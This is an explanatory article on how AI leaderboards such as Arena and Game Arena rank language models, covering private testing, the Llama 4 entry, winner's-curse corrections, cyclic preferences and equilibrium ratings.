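Singh and colleagues estimated that fully open-source models had received 8.9% of the data. Arena objected that open models had received 40.9%. Most of this disagreement comes from definitions, because Arena's figure includes models such as Llama, whose weights are public but whose training data is not. Singh and colleagues counted these separately, at 29.7%, which brings their total for both kinds of model to 38.6%.

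Appearing more often makes a model's rating more precise but doesn't directly raise it, and Arena weights the votes to correct for unequal sampling. But the developer also sees more of users' questions. To test how useful this data is, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model with different amounts of it. On Arena-Hard, the win rate against a Llama model rose from 23.5% with no Arena data in the training mix to 49.9% with 70%. Scores on MMLU fell slightly. Arena objected that Arena-Hard uses a fixed set of questions and a judge model. The experiment is good evidence that Arena data helps with similar questions, but it doesn't show how many points a company would gain in a rating based on human votes.

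Arena also retires older models. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, though Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. The 205 included 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of open ones. Retiring models can distort ratings if users' questions change. For example, the share of prompts in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a retired model that was good at Russian would have had little chance to benefit from this increase.

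In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the order of the others. But the researchers gave the models very uneven abilities, with one beating another 90% of the time on the first kind of task and 20% on the second. The simulation therefore shows that retiring models can distort a ranking, but not how much it distorted Arena's.

### The Llama 4 entry

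When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, a different version of the model took second place on Arena under a similar name. The entry's name ended in "Experimental", and Meta's launch announcement had credited the rating of 1,417 to an "experimental chat version". After users raised questions, Arena published more than 2,000 of its battles. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reprinted both the announcement and Arena's statement.

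Meta's Llama 4 entry wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoji, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). It fell from second to fifth with style control. The version that people could download ranked 32nd when Arena tested it. Choosing the luckiest of 27 equally good versions would add only about 10 points, which is probably too little to explain the drop to 32nd. Tuning for human preference is a more likely cause, and the smaller drop under style control suggests that the tuning affected more than length and formatting.

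Meta told The Verge that it experimented with many versions. *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, a heise online article, notes that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models. The entry was still a poor guide for anyone choosing a model, because a developer who downloaded Llama 4 because it ranked second would have got a different model from the one Arena ranked.

### What Arena has changed

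Arena now has rules to prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 case. A company that wants a leaderboard score before its model's full public release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, says that Arena will remove the model if the two differ. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models.

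Arena's policy still lets companies test as many versions privately as its system can handle, and Arena publishes a score only for a version that its maker releases. Arena has not adopted Singh and colleagues' proposals to publish every result and to set a fixed limit on private versions, such as three at a time.

Arena's sampling is now "typically uniform", with adjustments for accuracy and user experience. In April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) cited extra sampling of new and leading models as an example of these adjustments, but the current policy gives no example.

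Since September 2025, a model that Arena tested before release has carried a "preliminary" tag until it collects enough new votes, according to Arena's changelog. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena had proposed 2,000 new votes for models chosen from more than 10 versions. The current rule covers any model tested anonymously before release but doesn't specify a number of votes.

The number matters because old votes can keep part of the winner's curse in the rating. If Arena combines old and new votes, the expected overestimate is roughly:

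remaining overestimate = original overestimate × old votes / (old votes + new votes)

Arena correctly argues that the bias disappears with fresh votes, but this can take a long time. Suppose a model's score is 10 points too high after 3,000 votes. After another 2,000 votes, it would still be about 6 points too high. Reducing the error to 1 point would take 27,000 votes beyond the first 3,000.

The original overestimate can also be larger than 10 points. Arena may consider a rating stable after only 1,000 votes, when the standard error is nearly 10 points. The highest rating among 27 equally good versions would then be about 19 points too high.

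### Correcting a winner's score

The simplest remedy is to choose the winner with one set of votes and rate it with another. New votes don't depend on the luck that decided the selection, so a rating based only on them has no winner's curse, but its margin of error is wide until enough of them arrive. Arena already has the means to do this, since in July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards.

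If the old votes have to count, the company can disclose the rating of every version it tested. Readers could then estimate how much of the winner's lead came from luck. They could also use wider confidence intervals. If 27 versions each have a standard error of 5 points, widening every interval from ±10 to ±16 points makes it at least 95% likely that all 27 contain the true ratings. The winner's interval is one of the 27, so it is at least 95% likely to contain the winner's true rating.

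For benchmarks, Xu and colleagues correct the winner's score by imitating the selection. They draw a random sample of the tasks, find the system that scores highest on it, and subtract that system's score on the full benchmark from its score on the sample. They repeat this thousands of times and average the differences. Each sample is smaller than the benchmark (268 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified) so that luck can change the order of systems with similar scores. Smaller samples also exaggerate the effect of luck, so the researchers multiply the average by √(268/500), or about 0.73.

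This lowered the leaders' score on SWE-bench Verified from 79.2% to 78.3%. The correction of 0.9 points is larger than seven of the 13 increases in the benchmark's top score in 2025. On two benchmarks with only 50 tasks each, the corrections were 3.1 and 3.9 points.

Xu and colleagues checked the method by splitting the tasks of 14 benchmarks in half, choosing a winner on one half and scoring it on the other. The winners' scores were off by an average of 2.4 points before the correction and 0.7 points after it. The method can overcorrect when the gaps between systems are about as large as the chance errors. It also corrects only for the luck of which tasks are in the benchmark, and it includes only the systems on the leaderboard. If a company tests 27 versions privately and submits one, the method counts them as a single entry, and the winner's score stays too high.

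## Whether one rating can stand for capability

Even after an evaluator removes luck, setup advantages and evaluator preferences from a set of results, a single rating per model can fully describe those results only if the models' strengths lie on one line. On a line, A's lead over B plus B's lead over C equals A's lead over C, so the results of the first two pairings determine the third.

Models could instead behave like the moves in rock-paper-scissors. In this invented example, three models have played 100 games in each pairing:

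| Pairing | Actual win rate | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 90% | 50% |
| B against C | 90% | 50% |
| C against A | 90% | 50% |

Each model won 100 of its 200 games, so the Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same rating and predicts an even chance in every pairing. All three predictions are wrong by 40 percentage points.

### Cycles and stochastic transitivity

These results form a cycle, because A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. Stochastic transitivity refers to conditions that rule out such cycles. The table shows what three of these conditions require if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time.

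| Condition | Requirement for A against C | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | A wins at least half | 50% or more |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | A wins at least as often as in the more one-sided of the other two pairings | 70% or more |
| Bradley-Terry model | The log-odds add up | 78% |

If A actually beat C 55% of the time, the order A, B, C would still be right for every pairing, but no set of ratings could reproduce all three win rates. If C beat A more than half the time, no order would be right for every pairing.

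Luck can easily produce an apparent cycle. If a judge tossed a coin for each of three pairings, the results would form a cycle 25% of the time, in two of the eight possible outcomes. Even if the true win rates fit the Bradley-Terry model, at 60%, 60% and 69%, single verdicts would form a cycle 22% of the time. To show that a cycle is real, an evaluator therefore has to repeat each pairing until all three win rates in the cycle are clearly above half. Even that would not be enough on a leaderboard of 427 models, which has 12.9 million possible trios. If all the models were equally good and had all met, about 400 trios would show a cycle of three individually significant results by luck.

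Judge models sometimes produce cycles when they compare three answers to the same question. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports an intransitivity rate of 2% for GPT-4o when it gave graded verdicts, and a higher rate for the weaker Llama 3.1 8B. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* looked for cycles in trios of models with large and small gaps in ability, and found similar patterns whether or not it counted near-even preferences as ties. *ELSPR* (2025) reports that earlier attempts to reduce the problem with six prompt templates had limited success.

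Some of these cycles may come from position bias. A judge that always picks the first answer will create a cycle if the evaluator shows A before B, B before C, and C before A. A judge can also avoid cycles without being accurate, as it would if it always chose the longer answer. In the GPT-4o and Llama study, asking judges to reason before giving a verdict made them more accurate but also more intransitive.

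Cycles on single questions can cancel out over a whole benchmark, so they don't show that the models' overall win rates form a cycle. In Game Arena's poker matches, GPT-5 mini finished last of ten models, but Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues report that it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro, which finished eighth. Each pair played 200 series of 100 hands. If each series counts as a match, 65% is about four standard errors above 50%, so the result is unlikely to be luck.

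This result contradicts the ranking but doesn't establish a cycle, because the ranking is based on chips and the 65% is a share of matches. Grok 4 came third in chips despite having a winning record in only three of its nine pairings, because it won some pairings by large margins.

### How the mix of prompts decides the order

Overall results can form a cycle even when the models have a clear order on every task. Suppose coding, writing and translation each make up a third of the prompts. From best to worst, the models rank A, B, C on coding; B, C, A on writing; and C, A, B on translation. Across all prompts, A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. Groups of voters with different tastes can produce the same pattern.

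With only two models there can be no cycle, but the mix of prompts can still decide which one comes first:

| Task | A's win rate against B | Share of prompts in mix 1 | Share of prompts in mix 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 70% | 50% | 20% |
| Writing | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| A's overall win rate | | 55% | 46% |

Model A leads by 35 Elo points with the first mix of prompts and trails by 28 with the second. The order changes when coding falls below a third of the prompts. More votes can't show which mix is right, because that depends on what the reader wants to use the model for.

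Avelar Menendez and colleagues therefore let each model's strength vary with the prompt. Their data came from about 140,000 Arena votes, from which they used the battles between ten models and left out ties. The dataset tags each prompt with any of ten categories that apply. For a prompt tagged as both coding and mathematics, the formula is:

strength of model m = baseline of m + coding effect for m + mathematics effect for m

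The researchers again calculated each model's possible ranks from confidence intervals for the differences between models. These are the 95% ranges for five of the models on prompts with a single tag:

| Model | Coding | Creativity | Specificity | Problem solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1–4 | 2–7 | 2–9 | 1–8 |
| Grok 4 | 3–8 | 1–2 | 1 | 6–10 |
| Qwen-Max | 1–4 | 2–9 | 6–10 | 1–8 |
| o3 | 4–9 | 2–9 | 2–9 | 1–9 |
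| Amazon Nova Pro | 9–10 | 10 | 2–10 | 1–10 |

Rankings within a category seldom separate the models clearly. Across ten models and ten categories, the average range of plausible ranks covers nearly seven of the ten places, and only two of the 100 ranges contain a single rank. On problem solving, eight of the ten models could be first. Each range, taken on its own, is meant to include the model's true rank 95% of the time, so about five of the 100 could be wrong.

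The differences were clearer when the researchers combined tags. For complex coding prompts with six tags, Grok 4 ranked last and Qwen-Max ranked between first and third. For creative prompts, Grok 4 ranked first and Qwen-Max ranked between fourth and tenth. If these estimates are right, no single ranking of the two models holds for both kinds of work.

However, the formula assumes that tag effects are additive, so the result for complex coding is the sum of a baseline and six estimated effects. Grok 4 ranked fifth for coding alone and third for complexity alone, and the sum could be wrong if those tags interact. The fit also has no terms for style, so some of Grok 4's lead on creative prompts may come from how its answers look.

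### Copies of models and prompts

If strengths really lie on one line, adding a copy of a model doesn't change the expected gaps between the others. In the rock-paper-scissors example, it does. Suppose a company enters a second copy of A, which draws level with the first and gets the same results against B and C. With 100 games in every pairing, the wins become:

| Model | Wins in 300 games | Rating relative to A |
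|---|---|---|
| C | 190 | +72 |
| A (each copy) | 150 | 0 |
| B | 110 | −72 |

C now leads B by 144 points, although B beats C in 90% of their games. The second copy of A raises C's rating because C usually beats A, and lowers B's because B usually loses to A. Real near-copies, such as successive versions of one company's model, could have a similar but weaker effect.

Repeated prompts can also change a ranking. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Arena-Hard's 500 prompts with answers from 17 models. Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked first, so Liu and colleagues added copies of prompts it did badly on. By the time they had added 250 copies, it had fallen well down the Elo ranking.

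The researchers also simulated what would happen if developers kept building models to get the highest Elo rating. The models increasingly specialised in whichever skills were most common in the initial prompts. Adding new prompts chosen for how well they separated the existing models made the specialisation worse.

### Equilibrium ratings

Liu and colleagues instead treat evaluation as a game between three imaginary players. One picks a prompt, and the other two, the king and the rebel, each pick a model to answer it. The king scores up to +1 if a judge prefers the king's model and down to −1 if the judge prefers the rebel's. The rebel gets the opposite score, except for a penalty of −1 for picking the same model as the king. The prompt player scores more when the judge strongly prefers either answer, and so looks for prompts that separate the models.

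At a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing their own choices alone. A model's rating is what the king would gain by always picking it:

rating of model m = king's expected score with m − king's expected score at equilibrium

A rating of zero is the highest possible, because a positive one would mean the king could do better by switching.

In a two-player version of the rock-paper-scissors example, each player picks A, B and C a third of the time. If a second copy of A is added, the two copies share A's third and all the ratings stay equal. Copies of a prompt share their weight similarly. When Liu and colleagues added up to 500 copies of unfavourable prompts, Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed first. Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the judge, so its first place may reflect self-preference, but self-preference doesn't explain why its rank was stable under one method and fell under the other.

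Many games have more than one equilibrium, so the method needs a rule for choosing between them. A common rule starts from equal probabilities for every option, but copies of an option distort that starting point. If there is one copy of option A and three of option B, B gets 75% of the weight instead of 50%. The researchers replaced this rule with a measure called affinity entropy, which counts near-identical options as roughly one.

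The idea developed from a two-player version, in which one player picks an AI agent and the other picks a task that is hard for it. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) applied this to Atari games and found that humans tied with the best agents, which suggested that the agents had not yet surpassed human performance.

Equilibrium ratings have a drawback for ordinary users because they depend largely on a small set of prompts that separate the strongest models. A common request that all of those models handle well has little effect on the ratings. If 10,000 people ask for help with a cover letter, an equilibrium method treats most of those requests as redundant, but a company that receives them every day would want to count them all. Elo ratings better predict the average result on a known mix of prompts, while equilibrium ratings make more sense when nobody knows the right mix or someone might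 manipulate it.

### Werewolf and its roles

Kaggle uses an equilibrium rating for Werewolf, a game of hidden roles played in conversation. Two of the eight players are werewolves, who secretly eliminate the others at night. The other six try to identify the werewolves and vote them out by day. Two of the six, the seer and the doctor, have special powers, and the rest are ordinary villagers.

A raw win rate mixes a model's skill with its luck in roles and teammates. It also gives the werewolf role only a quarter of the weight, because two of the eight seats are werewolves. Suppose model A wins 70% of its games as a werewolf and 35% on the other side, while model B wins 50% and 45%. A wins about 44% of its games overall and B about 46%, but if the two sides counted equally, A would lead 52.5% to 47.5%.

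Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used 31,472 games to estimate how much each model contributes in each role, then combined these contributions into a net rating. The column is called "Equilibrium Rating" on the public leaderboard shown in Kelly's announcement. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash came first and second, with positive contributions on both sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast had negative contributions as the seer, who has to share private information without attracting suspicion. Readers can see weaknesses like this in the breakdown by role, but not in the net rating.

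### General capability, specific capability or preference

On one view, models have a general capability that ratings approximate, so ratings from one kind of task should predict results on another. *A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* offers some support. It fits about 38,000 matches in 30 games, played by 57 models and by human players, using a few skills that all the games share. The fitted skills can help predict how well models solve mathematical problems. But the framework uses several skills, and it separates winning completed games from avoiding failures such as timeouts and repeated illegal moves, whereas a single rating would combine the two.

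A second view is that only task-specific capability exists. The best evidence for it would be reversals between tasks that are too large for luck and that reappear in new tests. Game Arena's chess and poker results include some large ones:

| Model | Chess rating (Elo points) | Poker result (bb/100) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1,325 | −15.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,297 | +5.5 |
| o3 | 1,009 | +29.7 |
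| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +46.6 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 632 | −19.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −94.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +17.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | +12.8 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is only 0.12, though this estimate is very uncertain with nine models. The reversal between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 is much clearer. Gemini leads by 392 points in chess, but GPT leads by 62 bb/100 in poker, where each model played 180,000 hands.

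Both views can be partly right, because the correlation between tasks depends on which models are in the pool. Suppose a model's strength at each task is the sum of a general part and an unrelated specific part. The correlation between two tasks is then:

correlation = general variance / (general variance + specific variance)

In a pool that ranges from old, small models to the newest ones, the general part might have a standard deviation of 100 Elo points and the specific part 50, which would give a correlation of 0.80. Among the leading models, the general part might have a standard deviation of only 30 points. If the specific part stayed at 50, the correlation would be 0.26. A single rating could therefore be a good guide for choosing between an old model and a new one but a poor guide for choosing between two leading models.

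New tests don't necessarily measure separate capabilities. Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, had models play Blood on the Clocktower, a game similar to Werewolf, and argues that it reveals capabilities no other benchmark he knows of shows clearly. If existing chess, coding and mathematics scores predicted which models won, there would be less reason to think that winning requires a separate capability.

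Dividing capability into narrower tasks also leaves fewer results for each rating. One compromise is to publish an overall rating alongside a profile of skills. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Lanctot, 2026) describes a system that does this for ten games, weighting them equally so that games with more matches don't dominate the overall rating. Equal weights are still a choice, though, because adding another board game would give board-game skills more influence.

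A third view is that an arena measures preference and its operators should say so. This is the easiest claim to test, because the ratings only have to predict new votes from similar users on similar prompts. To show that the ratings also measure capability, the operators would need outside evidence, such as agreement with benchmarks that have correct answers. Compar:IA's unadjusted ratings correlate fairly well with the Epoch Capabilities Index, but a pool with a wide range of ability can produce such a correlation even if the ratings order its best models poorly.

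A better test would use pairs of leading models that the votes and the benchmarks rank in opposite orders. An evaluator could give each pair new tasks with checkable results, such as repairing software or finding errors in a contract, and see which ranking predicts the winner more often. If the votes predicted better, they would be measuring a capability that the benchmarks miss. If the benchmarks predicted better, the arena's ratings would be a weaker guide to that kind of work, though they could still be accurate about which answers users prefer.
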